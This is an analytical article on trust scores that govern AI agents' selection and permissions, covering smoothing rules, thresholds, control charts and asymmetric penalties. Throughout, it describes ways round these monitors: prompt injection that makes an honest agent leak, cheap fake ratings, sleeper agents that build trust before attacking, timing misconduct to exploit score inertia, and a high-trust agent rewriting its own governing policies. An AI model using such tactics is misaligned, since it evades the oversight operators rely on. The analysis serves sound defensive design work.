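# Trust scores for AI agents: smoothing compliance against risk, and how the scores fail

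## What a trust score for an AI agent is and what it decides

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks with some independence. It makes plans, calls software tools, and exchanges messages with people or other agents. A trust score is a number that a system keeps for each agent, updates as it observes the agent's work, and uses to decide how much work, influence or access the agent gets. Online marketplaces such as eBay scored their sellers on much the same principle long before AI agents existed. Trust scores matter for AI agents because developers now put many of them on one job, where one agent's error can spread to the rest.

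Jamshidi (2026), in *SGTO-MAS*, describes one such system with a pool of twenty agents. Ten reasoners work out answers, four verifiers check those answers for consistency, three tool agents run a fixed list of approved operations, and three planners break tasks into steps. The system picks a small team for each query, averaging 4.04 agents over 500 test runs, half of them with adversarial queries. A bigger team takes more computing time and gives an attack more places to enter, but a very small one may have no agent to catch a mistake, so the system always includes at least one reasoner, one verifier and one agent that can use tools. Each agent has a trust score between 0 and 1, which guides the choice within those limits.

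### The scoring loop

Suppose the system picks a tool agent to look up a customer's order. The agent finds the order and includes the customer's home address in its reply along with the delivery date. A monitor then examines what the agent did. Anything that produces a record of the agent's conduct can serve as the monitor, such as fixed rules, a log, a second language model acting as judge, or ratings from users and other agents. In Jamshidi's design, the monitor checks whether the agent followed policy, reasoned validly, stayed within its tool permissions and avoided unsafe disclosures, with different weights for different roles. The system also counts bad events: hallucinations (facts the model made up), unsafe tool calls, data leaks, and times the agent followed malicious instructions.

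The system computes a single number for the round from these findings, called the signal, and the leaked address lowers it. It then blends the signal into the agent's old trust score, so one bad round lowers the score without erasing the agent's history. When the next query arrives, the system uses the new score to decide whether to pick the agent again.

That decision affects what the system can learn next, because Jamshidi's procedure updates only the scores of agents that took part in a query. An agent with a low score tends to be left out, so it produces no evidence that could raise its score. An agent with a high score keeps it for as long as the agent goes unused. Microsoft's open-source toolkit for governing agents, announced in April, treats idle agents differently (Microsoft, 2026). Its scores run from 0 to 1000. According to *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on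 one of the company's blogs, they fall over time unless new positive signals arrive, so an idle agent gradually loses its standing.

### What the score is for

Jamshidi's system uses trust first to pick the team and then to weigh what the team produces. After the chosen agents answer, the system measures how far their answers agree, giving more weight to agreement between highly trusted agents. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, base their whole design on weights. In their main experiments, five agents answer each question, and a coordinating model can receive all the answers together with the agents' scores. An agent with a poor record can stay on the team, but its answer counts for little. In one variant, the scores also affect which agents communicate, because each agent exchanges messages only with its neighbours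 in a line ordered by score.

Microsoft's toolkit uses the score to set an agent's permissions. Below 400, an agent can only read, and only inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do no damage. From 400 it gets standard tools, and from 700 it can coordinate other agents and use more powerful tools. At 900 it has full access to the system and can change policies. New agents start at the bottom. Fixed rules apply alongside the score. For example, a sample policy in mosiddi's post requires two approvals before any deletion.

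Supervision can vary with trust too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks from one agent to another, proposes spending caps and compulsory oversight for low-trust agents and very little intervention for high-trust ones. If an agent's reputation fell suddenly, the framework would immediately revoke its active access credentials. Lighter supervision saves money, which is much of the reason to keep scores, but it also makes problems that should lower an agent's score harder to detect as the score rises.

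A trust score can also affect what an agent earns. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of autonomous agents, ties an agent's reward to its reputation and sets a minimum reputation for taking on missions. It bars agents from buying or transferring reputation. Reputation also affects earnings in human markets, without anyone designing it to. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru report in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* that reputable sellers can charge more. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) instead prices each job individually, using an underwriter who reviews the job, quotes the customer a premium, and may demand collateral from the agent.

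The harshest use of a trust score is to expel an agent. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) proposes a separate service that rates every message between agents and keeps a record for each sender. In a fully automatic system, the service can flag, isolate or restrict an agent that repeatedly breaks the rules. Where people oversee the work, as in a software project, developers can read the record and repair the agent.

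A system can use the score as a weight or compare it with a threshold, the minimum score an agent needs for a given task or permission. A weight changes gradually with the score, so a small error does little harm. With a threshold, a small change in the score can change what an agent is allowed to do. In Microsoft's scheme, for example, an agent at 699 is one point short of being able to coordinate other agents. Bad luck can push an honest agent below the threshold, and a dishonest agent needs only enough points to reach it.

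### Who keeps the score

In Jamshidi's system and Microsoft's toolkit, one operator runs the monitor, controls the update rule and acts on the result. A public reputation, by contrast, is one that many parties contribute to and read. The most prominent example for AI agents is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a standard for public registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It is meant to let agents from different organisations find and hire one another without earlier dealings. Its safeguards, which include client feedback, are meant to be stronger when the stakes are higher, so a medical diagnosis would call for more protection than a pizza order.

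*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 pieces of feedback on three blockchains up to mid-May 2026. The registry stores ratings but computes no official score. Whoever looks up an agent chooses which reviewers and categories to include and gets back an average, so two buyers can look up the same agent on the same day and act on different numbers. Anyone except the agent's registered owner or operator can leave a rating, and the registry requires no proof that the reviewer ever used the agent.

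Hoffman and colleagues note that a central authority is simpler and can audit the whole record, but everyone has to trust it, and if it fails the whole system fails. Spreading the work over many participants removes the single point of failure but gives attackers more openings. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, add that a platform's operator can suspend a participant, demand verified payment details and find out who is behind an account. Open markets for AI agents mostly lack these powers, so whoever controls an agent can drop an identity with a damaged reputation and come back under a new one.

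A score can also be entirely private. In the negotiation experiments of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), an agent rates every other party at the end of an episode and uses the rating to update a score that it shows to no one. Forged reviews can't affect this score, but the agent learns nothing from anyone else's experience. *Intelligent AI Delegation* combines public and private assessments. It defines reputation as the public history of an agent's reliability, and trust as the private threshold each delegator sets for a task, so an agent with an excellent public record can still fall short of a hospital's threshold.

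### An adversary without write access

In Jamshidi's threat model, the adversary can inject instructions into prompts, poison the documents that agents read, exploit tools and manipulate agents. It cannot directly change the trust scores or the procedure that selects agents, so it can affect the scores only through the inputs used to compute them. Without this limit, an attacker could give itself a perfect score whatever the update rule.

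The most obvious way for the adversary to manipulate a score is through its own conduct. *Intelligent AI Delegation* gives the example of an agent that builds up a spotless record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The adversary can also work through other agents. It might plant an instruction in a web page that a competitor's tool agent will read. If the instruction makes that agent leak a file, the monitor records the leak and the agent's score falls, although its owner did nothing wrong. Where the score depends on ratings, the adversary can supply them. Xiong and colleagues calculate that on ERC-8004, a single top rating costing a few cents at most can lift the median agent past a threshold of 90 out of 100.

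Ratings can also matter inside a single operator's system. Ebrahimi and colleagues sometimes have a language model read the agents' discussion and judge how much each agent contributed, so what one agent writes can affect another's score. They hide the judge's scores from the agents to make them harder to game.

Engineers have to ensure that nobody can write the score. Microsoft evidently does not take this for granted, since its toolkit can simulate manipulation of trust scores as one of the faults used to test a system. But an agent in the toolkit's top tier, with a score of 900, is allowed to change policies. Operators use policies to set the thresholds for each tier, so such an agent could perhaps rewrite the rules that govern it. Operators can reconfigure the tiers, and one who wanted to rule this out would have to bar every agent from changing policies, whatever its score.

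### Fault or strategy

The tool agent that leaked a customer's address could have done so for several reasons. The model may have made a random error, as language models sometimes do on tasks they usually get right. The provider may have switched to a new version of the model that handles personal data differently. A document the agent read may have contained an instruction to include the address. Or the person who controls the agent may have wanted the address and judged this a good moment to take it. If the monitor records only the leak, the signal drops by the same amount in every case, and the score changes in the same way.

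Older reputation systems had the same problem. Hoffman and colleagues mention networks whose computers relay data for one another, where an honest machine with a temporarily bad connection can look unreliable and lose service. For AI agents, *DynaTrust* (2026) tries to handle both occasional hallucinations and sleeper agents, which work normally until a trigger sets off harmful behaviour.

Ebrahimi and colleagues use one score for both adversarial and weak agents. This seems reasonable for weighting answers to the next query, since a wrong answer deserves little weight whatever caused it. The cause matters a great deal, though, when designing the rule that updates the score. The prospect of losing trust can deter an agent that weighs the gains from misconduct against the consequences, but it doesn't prevent random errors. Those errors also occur at about the same rate under any rule, whereas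 a strategic agent that knows the rule can plan around it. A rule that works well against random errors may therefore work badly against strategic agents, and a rule harsh enough to stop them will punish some honest agents for random errors.

A trustworthy agent that carries out a human's malicious instruction may suffer unfair damage to its reputation, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls for audits that separate failures of execution from malicious orders. Jamshidi's penalty, by contrast, lowers an agent's score for being susceptible to malicious instructions. That is defensible, because an agent that anybody can talk into leaking information is dangerous to use even if the people behind it mean no harm. But it also lets attackers lower an honest agent's score.

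### Four views on keeping the score

The simplest view, reflected in Jamshidi's basic update, is that a system should keep one smoothed number per agent, mix each new signal into it at a fixed rate, and act on the result. Others hold that trust should fall faster than it rises, and *DynaTrust* gives bad evidence much more weight than good. A third view is that the system should count the observations behind each score and state its uncertainty because, as Gatta and colleagues point out, the same score can mean very different things after a handful of jobs and after a long history. A fourth view puts hard limits and deposits ahead of any average. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that a buyer who turns a reputation score directly into payments has no limit on possible losses, and *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) has providers put down collateral that pays users for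 proven violations.

Choosing between these views requires comparing update rules and also knowing how much of an agent's conduct reaches the monitor. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026) gives reasons to worry about this: agents can tune their work to the evaluation, skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another, and checks range from quick automated tests to costly expert review. The choice also depends on whether an agent can profit by behaving well until others trust it and then misusing that trust, and on who besides the agent can raise or lower the inputs. Finally, it requires testing whether groups of AI agents do better work with trust scores than without them.

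## The case for a single smoothed score

The view that one smoothed number is enough starts from the update rule that Jamshidi gives for SGTO-MAS:

T(t+1) = λT(t) + (1 − λ)(S(t) − R(t))

T(t) is the agent's trust score at round t. S(t) is its compliance score, from 0 to 1, which measures how well the agent kept to its rules in that round. R(t) is the risk penalty for bad events. The signal, x, is S − R. The smoothing factor λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old score carries over. If λ is 0.9, nine-tenths of the new score comes from the old one and one-tenth from the latest signal.

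The risk penalty is a weighted sum, R = ν₁h + ν₂u + ν₃d + ν₄m, where h, u, d and m stand for hallucinations, unsafe tool use, data leakage and susceptibility to malicious instructions. The weights ν (nu) set how heavily each one counts. After every update, the system replaces any score below 0 with 0 and any score above 1 with 1.

Statisticians call this exponential smoothing, and it is popular for scoring agents beyond SGTO-MAS. For example, *Skillsets on the Chain* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a trust score on a blockchain and calls λ the "credit inertia factor". Rewriting the formula as T + (1 − λ)(x − T) shows that each round closes a fixed fraction, 1 − λ, of the gap between the agent's score T and its latest signal x.

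### How fast the past fades

Yesterday's score already contains the day before's, so substituting the formula into itself shows what a score consists of:

T(t+1) = (1 − λ)[x(t) + λx(t−1) + λ²x(t−2) + …] + λᵗ⁺¹T(0)

Each signal has λ times the weight of the one after it. At λ = 0.9, the latest signal has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one before that 0.081. A signal loses half its weight after h rounds, where λʰ = 0.5, so its half-life is h = ln 0.5 / ln λ. That is one round for λ = 0.5, 6.6 rounds for λ = 0.9 and 69 rounds for λ = 0.99. The last term is the agent's starting score, which fades slowly under heavy smoothing. At λ = 0.99, it still makes up 37% of the weight after 100 rounds.

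The half-life counts only rounds in which the agent worked, because SGTO-MAS doesn't change the scores of idle agents. In Jamshidi's tests, the system chose one of its three tool agents for every query, but a planner for only about half of them. If it shared the work evenly within each role, a half-life of 6.6 rounds would take about 20 queries for a tool agent and 40 for a planner. The same leak would therefore affect a planner's score for twice as long, though nobody chose to penalize planners for longer.

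### What one violation costs

Suppose an honest round gives a signal of 0.95, and an agent has behaved well long enough for its score to settle at 0.95. Then it leaks a customer's address. The monitor gives that round S = 0.4 and R = 0.5, so x = −0.1. At λ = 0.9 the new score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.845. At λ = 0.5 it is 0.425, and at λ = 0.99 it is 0.9395, which would still be above most thresholds.

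If the agent goes back to honest work, the gap between its score and 0.95 is multiplied by λ each round. At λ = 0.5, the gap starts at 0.525 and halves each round, so the agent passes 0.9 after four honest rounds and 0.94 after six. At λ = 0.9, the gap starts at only 0.105 but closes more slowly, so the agent needs eight honest rounds to pass 0.9 and 23 to pass 0.94.

So a larger λ makes the drop smaller but longer-lasting, without changing the total shortfall. The shortfall summed over all later rounds is (1 − λ) × 1.05 × (1 + λ + λ² + …), which equals 1.05 whatever λ is.

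The choice of λ matters little where the score weights an agent's answers, since the agent loses about the same influence in total, but it matters a lot where the score must meet a threshold. If an agent needs 0.8 to handle customer data, the leak at λ = 0.9 leaves it above the threshold, and it loses no jobs. At λ = 0.5, its score falls far below the threshold and needs two honest rounds to recover. The agent may never get those rounds if the threshold also keeps it from working.

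### Steadiness against speed

Signals vary even when an agent's conduct doesn't. Some tasks are harder than others, and a language model acting as judge may mark the same work differently on different days. Suppose the signals of an unchanging agent scatter independently around their average with variance σ². The new score is λ times the old one plus (1 − λ) times a fresh signal, so once the score has settled its variance V must satisfy

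V = λ²V + (1 − λ)²σ²

and therefore V = σ²(1 − λ)/(1 + λ). Raising λ makes the score steadier, but it also lengthens the half-life.

The table shows what this means for an honest agent whose signals average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, where the threshold is 0.75. It assumes that the noise roughly follows a bell curve. The last column gives the number of rounds until the agent's expected score falls below the threshold if its conduct suddenly worsens and its signals average 0.6 from then on.

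| λ | Half-life in rounds | Standard deviation of the score | Rounds an honest agent spends below 0.75 | Rounds to fall below 0.75 after conduct worsens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.058 | 19% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.023 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.007 | practically none | 29 |

At λ = 0.5 the system detects the change at once but excludes an honest agent about a fifth of the time. At λ = 0.99 it hardly ever excludes an honest agent, but it lets a deteriorating agent continue for 29 rounds. With these numbers, λ = 0.9 looks like a sensible compromise, though less so if a single bad round could do serious harm.

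Assuming that errors follow a bell curve also makes the score look more reliable than it is, because real mistakes tend to be rare and large. Suppose the agent from the previous example, with its score of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.8, accidentally leaks something in one round out of twenty. At λ = 0.9, its score stays above the threshold after one accident, but a second within eight rounds takes it below. About a third of its accidents will be followed by another that soon. Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic too. If hard tasks come in batches, or the judge dislikes an agent's style of writing, the errors go in the same direction and smoothing removes much less of them.

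Wang, Hang and Singh (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, call the choice of smoothing factor a "crucial trade-off between accuracy and evidence", and complain that programmers usually set it by hand. A score with a short memory reflects what an agent is doing now, while one with a long memory reflects its overall character. Which predicts better depends on the agent, so an operator who applies one λ to every agent will get some of them wrong.

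Their own method adjusts the factor for each agent, so nobody has to guess its value. It uses the agent's past to predict its present conduct, then gives the past more weight if the prediction is accurate and less if it isn't. But the system then has to keep a second running estimate for every agent, and the score would presumably respond most slowly when an agent with a long, steady record first misbehaves.

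### Why one number might be enough

A single smoothed score is easy to store, update and check. A system with twenty agents stores twenty numbers, and each update takes a couple of multiplications. The system can delete old signals, which may be useful if they describe leaked customer data. Anyone who has the previous score, the new signal and λ can check an update with a pocket calculator. An agent's owner who disputes a score can also see how much each round contributed, but only if the operator keeps a log of the signals instead of deleting them.

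The best reason to take this view seriously is mathematical. In 1956 the economist Milton Friedman proposed that people predict their future income by exponential smoothing of their past income, but he defended this only informally, as plausible. In 1960 John Muth asked under what conditions Friedman's method would be the best possible forecast. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, a lecture with worked code, derives his answer using the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements.

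Muth's answer was a random walk observed with noise. The hidden quantity moves by a small random step each period, as likely up as down, and keeps its new level until the next step. The observer sees only a reading of it with fresh random error added. Under these assumptions, the smoothed average of past readings has the smallest expected squared error of any linear forecast. It is also the best forecast for every future period, so the same number can be used for the next round and for a round next month.

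For trust, the hidden quantity would be the agent's true reliability. It might drift as the agent's work changes or as the documents it relies on go out of date, and the monitor takes a noisy reading of it each round. If this description is fair, a system gains nothing by storing the full history, because the current score already contains everything from that history that helps predict the agent's average conduct.

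The result also determines the right λ. The Kalman filter gives the new reading a weight of K = P/(P + σ²), where P is the uncertainty about the hidden quantity just before the reading and σ² is the variance of the noise. In the long run, each reading removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds, so PK equals the variance of the random steps. In a QuantEcon example, the steps have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The weight on the new reading is then 0.181, so λ is 0.819 and the half-life is about three and a half rounds.

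By the same equations, λ = 0.9 is right when the typical step in an agent's reliability is about a tenth as large as the noise in the monitor. For λ = 0.99 the ratio is a hundredth, and for λ = 0.5 it is about 0.7. An operator could estimate both quantities from the logs instead of guessing λ. The right λ is smaller when the monitor is less noisy, so anyone who improves the monitor should also lower λ to give old observations less weight.

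The logs also provide a way to test whether the random walk is a reasonable description. Pollock, in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, starts from the same two equations and shows that the changes between successive readings form a first-order moving average. Neighbouring changes should therefore tend to have opposite signs, because an unlucky reading produces a fall and then a rebound. Changes further apart should be unrelated. If the signals fail this test, one smoothed number may not be enough.

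However, the argument relies on strong assumptions. Squared error treats rating an agent 0.1 too high as being as bad as rating it 0.1 too low, which is hard to accept when a low rating wastes a good worker and a high one gives a leaky agent access to medical files. Muth's model also assumes that its steps are independent of the forecast, which fails if an agent knows its score and plans around it. Wang and colleagues similarly assume that each agent behaves according to a fixed type and doesn't respond to rewards or penalties, so their scores are meant to tell good agents from bad ones, not to make agents behave better.

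### When conduct jumps

Many of the most important changes in an AI agent, such as a new model version or a planted instruction, happen all at once. Muth's smoother treats such a jump as mostly noise at first, because it assumes the underlying value changes in small steps, in which case a very bad reading usually is noise.

Factories have long handled this problem with quality-control charts, which track a measurement, such as the width of a part, and raise an alarm when it passes a limit. The charts that Walter Shewhart introduced in 1924 apply the limit to each reading separately, while later ones apply it to a smoothed average. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated how many readings each kind of chart needs, on average, to raise an alarm. To compare the charts fairly, they set the limits so that each would give one false alarm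 per 500 readings. They use λ for the weight of the new reading, so the table converts their figures to the convention used here. The table gives the size of the jump in standard deviations of a single reading.

| Size of jump | No smoothing | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 201 | 88.8 | 31.3 | 29.3 |
| 1 | 54.6 | 17.5 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.93 | 2.87 | 4.03 |
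| 4 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 2.19 | 3.11 |

Smoothing is very good at detecting small, lasting changes. A half-step decline that takes 201 readings to detect from individual readings takes about 30 with a heavily smoothed average. For large jumps, however, the heaviest smoothing takes more than twice as long as no smoothing. The added delay is only about two readings, which is tolerable when monitoring bolt production, but an agent leaking customer records could do all the damage in that time.

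Trust scores are likely to do much worse than these charts. A smoothed average barely moves when nothing is wrong, so Lucas and Saccucci can place its limits very close to the target. The limit is 3.09 standard deviations away with no smoothing, but only 0.3 at λ = 0.97. Designers of trust scores tend to choose thresholds for other reasons, such as round numbers or how dangerous a tool is, and these thresholds don't move closer when somebody raises λ. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the agent at 0.95 starts committing a violation every round. Its score falls below the threshold after six violations at λ = 0.9, but only after 56 at λ = 0.99.

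A good record makes the delay longer. Quality engineers call this the inertia problem, because a chart's earlier readings can make it slower to detect a change. Lucas and Saccucci looked at the worst case for a chart with λ of about 0.87, in which the average is near one limit when the process jumps towards the other. A jump of three standard deviations then takes 4.2 readings to detect instead of 2.6. They thought this case highly unlikely. That is true in a factory, where faults aren't deliberately timed, but an agent's owner can choose when the agent misbehaves.

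Woodall and Mahmoud (2005), in *The Inertial Properties of Quality Control Charts*, measure inertia by the largest single deviation that fails to set off an immediate alarm, which they call the signal resistance. A trust score has an equivalent. If the agent's score is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.8, the signal at λ = 0.5 only has to fall below 0.65 for the agent to lose its place. At λ = 0.9 it has to fall below −0.55, which takes something much worse than the leak in the example. If the worst possible round, with no compliance and the maximum penalty, gives a signal of −1, then no single act can take this agent below the threshold when λ is above about 0.92.

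Woodall and Mahmoud support the standard remedy of keeping the smoothed chart and adding a limit on individual readings, especially where the smoothing is heavy. The chart then signals an alarm if either the average or the latest reading is beyond its limit. Lucas and Saccucci suggest setting the individual limit at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations, so that it catches large jumps without adding many false alarms. Under this rule, an agent would be suspended after one serious leak, whatever its score.

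The individual limit works badly if the monitor sometimes produces wild readings, for instance because a judging model misclassifies a harmless reply as a leak. Lucas and Saccucci advise against using it in that case and consider the opposite rule, under which the chart ignores one extreme reading and raises the alarm only after two in a row. They don't recommend that rule as routine either, because a monitor that often produces wild readings should be fixed. In a trust score, the rule would also ignore a single real leak. It seems safer to apply the individual limit to events that the system can verify, such as a file leaving the network, and to use the average for matters of judgement.

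Lucas and Saccucci also disagree with choosing λ by how well it would have forecast past data. They think the past offers some guidance, but that a chart should be designed to catch changes that haven't happened yet. They start with the size of jump an engineer most wants to catch and find the λ that catches it fastest. With one false alarm per 500 readings, the best λ is about 0.95 for a jump of half a standard deviation, 0.85 to 0.88 for one standard deviation, and 0.3 to 0.34 for three. An operator who follows Muth and fits λ to a year of quiet logs will probably choose heavy smoothing, because quiet logs show little drift, and that is the wrong setting for when the model changes. Lucas and Saccucci's advice is better here because a trust score is needed mainly when an agent's behavior stops resembling its past.

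### What the rule leaves unsettled

All of this assumes that the signal is well defined. In SGTO-MAS the signal is less clear than the one-line formula makes it look, and two engineers working from Jamshidi's description could build systems that behave quite differently.

The compliance score S and the risk penalty R overlap, because much of what raises S is the absence of what raises R. In the worked example, the leak lowered S from 0.95 to 0.4 and raised R from 0 to 0.5. At λ = 0.9, these changes together lowered the smoothed score from 0.95 to 0.845. The change in S alone would have lowered it to 0.895, and the change in R alone to 0.9.

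An injected instruction can lower the trust score even more. If a poisoned web page persuades an agent to send a file through a tool it shouldn't use, the agent has followed a malicious instruction, used a tool unsafely and leaked data, so a single event adds to three of the four terms in R and also lowers S. With equal weights of 0.25 and a full mark for each offence, R would be 0.75. A designer may want a penalty that large, but its size depends on how many categories the event falls into, so a leak of the same file with no tool involved could bring a much smaller penalty.

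Jamshidi also calls R the "cumulative" risk penalty, which almost certainly means that R adds up the four kinds of event within one round, since every term in the equation belongs to round t. If R were a running total over the agent's whole history, the system would count that history twice, because the smoothed score already contains it. After one leak with a penalty of 0.5, every later honest round would give a signal of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, and the score would settle at 0.45 and never recover. After a second leak, the signal would be −0.05 even in honest rounds, and the score would fall to 0 for good. It would be strange to choose a smoothing factor so carefully and then make it irrelevant in this way.

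It is unclear how the system should measure bad events. If h is the number of hallucinations, an agent that writes forty pages in a round will tend to get a higher penalty than one that writes a sentence, even if the longer work is more accurate per page. If h is a rate, an agent that invents a fact could lower its penalty by adding pages of safe filler.

Of the limits at 0 and 1, only the floor at 0 affects the score. The signal can't exceed 1, because S is at most 1 and R is never negative, so a score that starts between 0 and 1 can't rise above 1 even without a cap. Signals can be negative, but once an agent is at 0, further wrongdoing doesn't lower the score it carries into later rounds. Without the floor, a long series of the worst possible rounds would take the score close to −1, and at λ = 0.9 the agent would then need 14 honest rounds to reach 0.5. With the floor it needs eight, the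 same as an agent that only just reached 0. The floor keeps the scale readable and gives a repaired agent a way back. But it also leaves an agent at 0 with no reason to hold back, and the score no longer distinguishes minor offenders from dangerous ones.

An implementer also has to apply the floor at the right point. Jamshidi applies it to the score after blending. If a programmer applied it to the signal instead, every negative signal would become 0, and an agent at 0.95 would drop to 0.855 whether the signal was −0.1 or −1. The two versions look almost identical in code, but the second caps how much a single round can lower the score.

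Jamshidi's algorithm for handling a query includes a step that initialises the trust scores. Taken literally, this would erase every agent's history before each new query. The surrounding text makes clear that scores should carry over, so the step presumably means loading the stored values, but implementers have to infer this.

Finally, Jamshidi gives no value for λ or for any of the four risk weights. The published settings include the number of agents, the size of the search and the limits on the score, and the sensitivity tests vary other parameters. Without the missing values, outsiders can't recompute a score, which undercuts one of the main arguments for the rule. They also can't tell how many violations the system tolerates. If the threshold is 0.8 and each violation is as serious as the leaked address, the earlier agent with a score of 0.95 loses its place after one violation when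 λ = 0.5, but can commit fifteen in a row and keep it when λ = 0.99.

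## The case for losing trust faster than it is gained

Symmetric smoothing restores trust as quickly as it removes it. At λ = 0.5, the agent that leaked a customer's address needs only four honest rounds to bring its score back above 0.9. Several designers of trust systems consider this too lenient and give bad observations a larger effect than good ones.

In the simplest version, a good round raises the score T by a(1 − T) and a bad round lowers it by bT, with b larger than a. If a and b are equal, this is ordinary smoothing with signals of 1 and 0. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, a bad round halves the score, so an agent at 0.95 falls to 0.475 and then needs 33 good rounds to pass 0.9.

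The main argument for losing trust faster than it is gained is that a violation is stronger evidence about an agent than a compliant round. Suppose hijacked agents break a rule in 20% of rounds and honest agents do so by accident in 1%. A violation is then 20 times as likely to come from a hijacked agent as from an honest one, while a compliant round is only about 1.24 times as likely to come from an honest one. If we multiply these ratios across rounds, it takes about 14 compliant rounds to cancel out one violation.

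The argument weakens as the monitor becomes less accurate. If the monitor flags honest agents in 5% of rounds instead of 1%, a hijacked agent is only four times as likely as an honest one to be flagged, and about eight compliant rounds cancel out a flag. The right ratio between a and b therefore depends on the monitor's error rate, but designers often fix it in advance. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training agents that both cooperate and compete, uses a ratio of three to one. On that platform, trust takes roughly 60 steps of steady cooperation to build and about 15 steps of steady defection to collapse.

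### Reacting to the direction of change

The idea is older than AI agents. In 2005, Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard*, applied it to peer-to-peer networks, in which computers dealt with one another without a central operator. Their score combines current conduct, history and the direction of change:

T = αc + βH + g(c − H)

Here c is the average rating in the latest interval and H is a weighted average of ratings from earlier intervals. The last term has a small weight, g₁, when conduct is improving and a larger one, g₂, when it is getting worse.

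One of their tests used α = 0.2, β = 0.8, g₁ = 0.05 and g₂ = 0.2. A computer with a history (H) of 0.95 and a latest rating (c) of 0.2 gets a score (T) of 0.65, while one with a history of 0.2 and a latest rating of 0.95 gets only 0.39. Because α and β add up to 1, the formula simplifies to T = H + (α + g)(c − H). The latest rating therefore has a weight of 0.4 when conduct gets worse (g = g₂) and 0.25 when it improves (g = g₁).

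That asymmetry is much milder than Srivatsa and colleagues recommend. They advise making g₂ larger than β, which here means above 0.8. The latest interval would then have a weight above 1, so the score would overshoot. With g₂ = 0.9, the first computer's score would drop to 0.125, below even its latest rating.

History can be asymmetric too. The paper's "pessimistic" version weights each past interval by one divided by its rating, so low-rated intervals count for more. Four intervals at 0.95 and one at 0.2 give a history of 0.54, compared with a plain average of 0.80.

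Srivatsa and colleagues simulated a network of 1,024 computers in which the malicious ones switched between good and bad behaviour every ten time units. They measured the gap between an attacker's conduct and its score (conduct minus score), averaged over a long time. Symmetric smoothing makes this average gap zero, because the score is too high in some periods and too low in others by the same total amount. With their own score the gap was positive, and it grew in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02 as the memory increased from 5 to 10 to 15 intervals.

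So a penalty for deterioration works much better when the system remembers more than one of the attacker's cycles. An attacker who knows the length of the memory can adjust its cycle to match, so the paper proposes storing older intervals in compressed form, with eight numbers covering 256 intervals. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of memory length, because the longest memory also came with a heavier weight on history. More importantly, a positive cost only means that the score underrates an agent on average. An honest computer with erratic ratings would also be underrated, and the simulation of switching attackers didn't measure by how much.

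### Counting a violation many times over

*DynaTrust* applies the idea to sleeper agents. A small language model screens each instruction that one agent sends to another. If it isn't confident that the instruction is safe, a jury of agents with relevant skills and sufficient trust scores votes on it. Each vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust score and stated confidence.

The verdict then updates the agent's score. The system keeps running totals of good evidence, G, and bad evidence, B. A safe interaction adds w to G, and an unsafe one adds wΨ to B, where w is larger for critical tasks and Ψ (psi) is a penalty factor much larger than 1. The score is T = G/(G + B). If T falls below 0.3, the system cuts off the agent and replaces it with a fresh copy that has the same role but none of its memory.

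The paper gives no value for Ψ, so suppose it is 10, w is 1, and an agent starts with G = 1 and B = 0. After 20 safe interactions, one violation lowers its score from 1 to 0.68, and it needs 69 more safe interactions to get back to 0.9. That penalty is severe, but the totals never decay, so a long record protects the agent. This is a problem for a defence against agents that build up trust before they attack. Isolating the agent takes five consecutive violations after 20 safe interactions and 47 after 200.

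The tests mixed ordinary programming tasks with harmful requests at a ratio of five to one. They covered four multi-agent frameworks and five language models, all released by 2025. The table gives the averages.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after any failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
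| *DynaTrust* | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The asymmetric score is the lenient option in this comparison. It stops almost as many attacks as immediate isolation and disrupts hardly any ordinary work. When the researchers removed the trust history from the system, the share of attacks it stopped fell by about 5 to 21 percentage points, and the share of ordinary tasks it wrongly flagged rose by about 2 to 8 points. This is good evidence for keeping a history, but not for making the score asymmetric, because the researchers didn't test a version with a symmetric score.

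In one run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the agent lost trust sharply at turns 7 and 34 but recovered some of it each time. The system didn't isolate the agent until turn 69. The screening model and the jury could still block individual instructions until then, so the delay matters mainly for attacks they fail to recognise.

### Taking away a fraction

*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (Thottungal Valapu, Saha and colleagues, 2024) uses a different rule for companies that make and sell computer chips, called additive increase and multiplicative decrease. When a chip passes inspection, every seller that handled it gains reputation equal to its sale price. When an authority confirms that a chip is defective, the rule divides the maker's reputation by a factor m, and sellers further along a trusted supply chain can lose less. A company with a large reputation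 therefore loses more from a defect than a newcomer does, whereas under *DynaTrust* a long record reduces the penalty.

To compare companies of different ages, the scheme divides each company's reputation by the reputation it would have had with no defects. The result is a score between 0 and 1.

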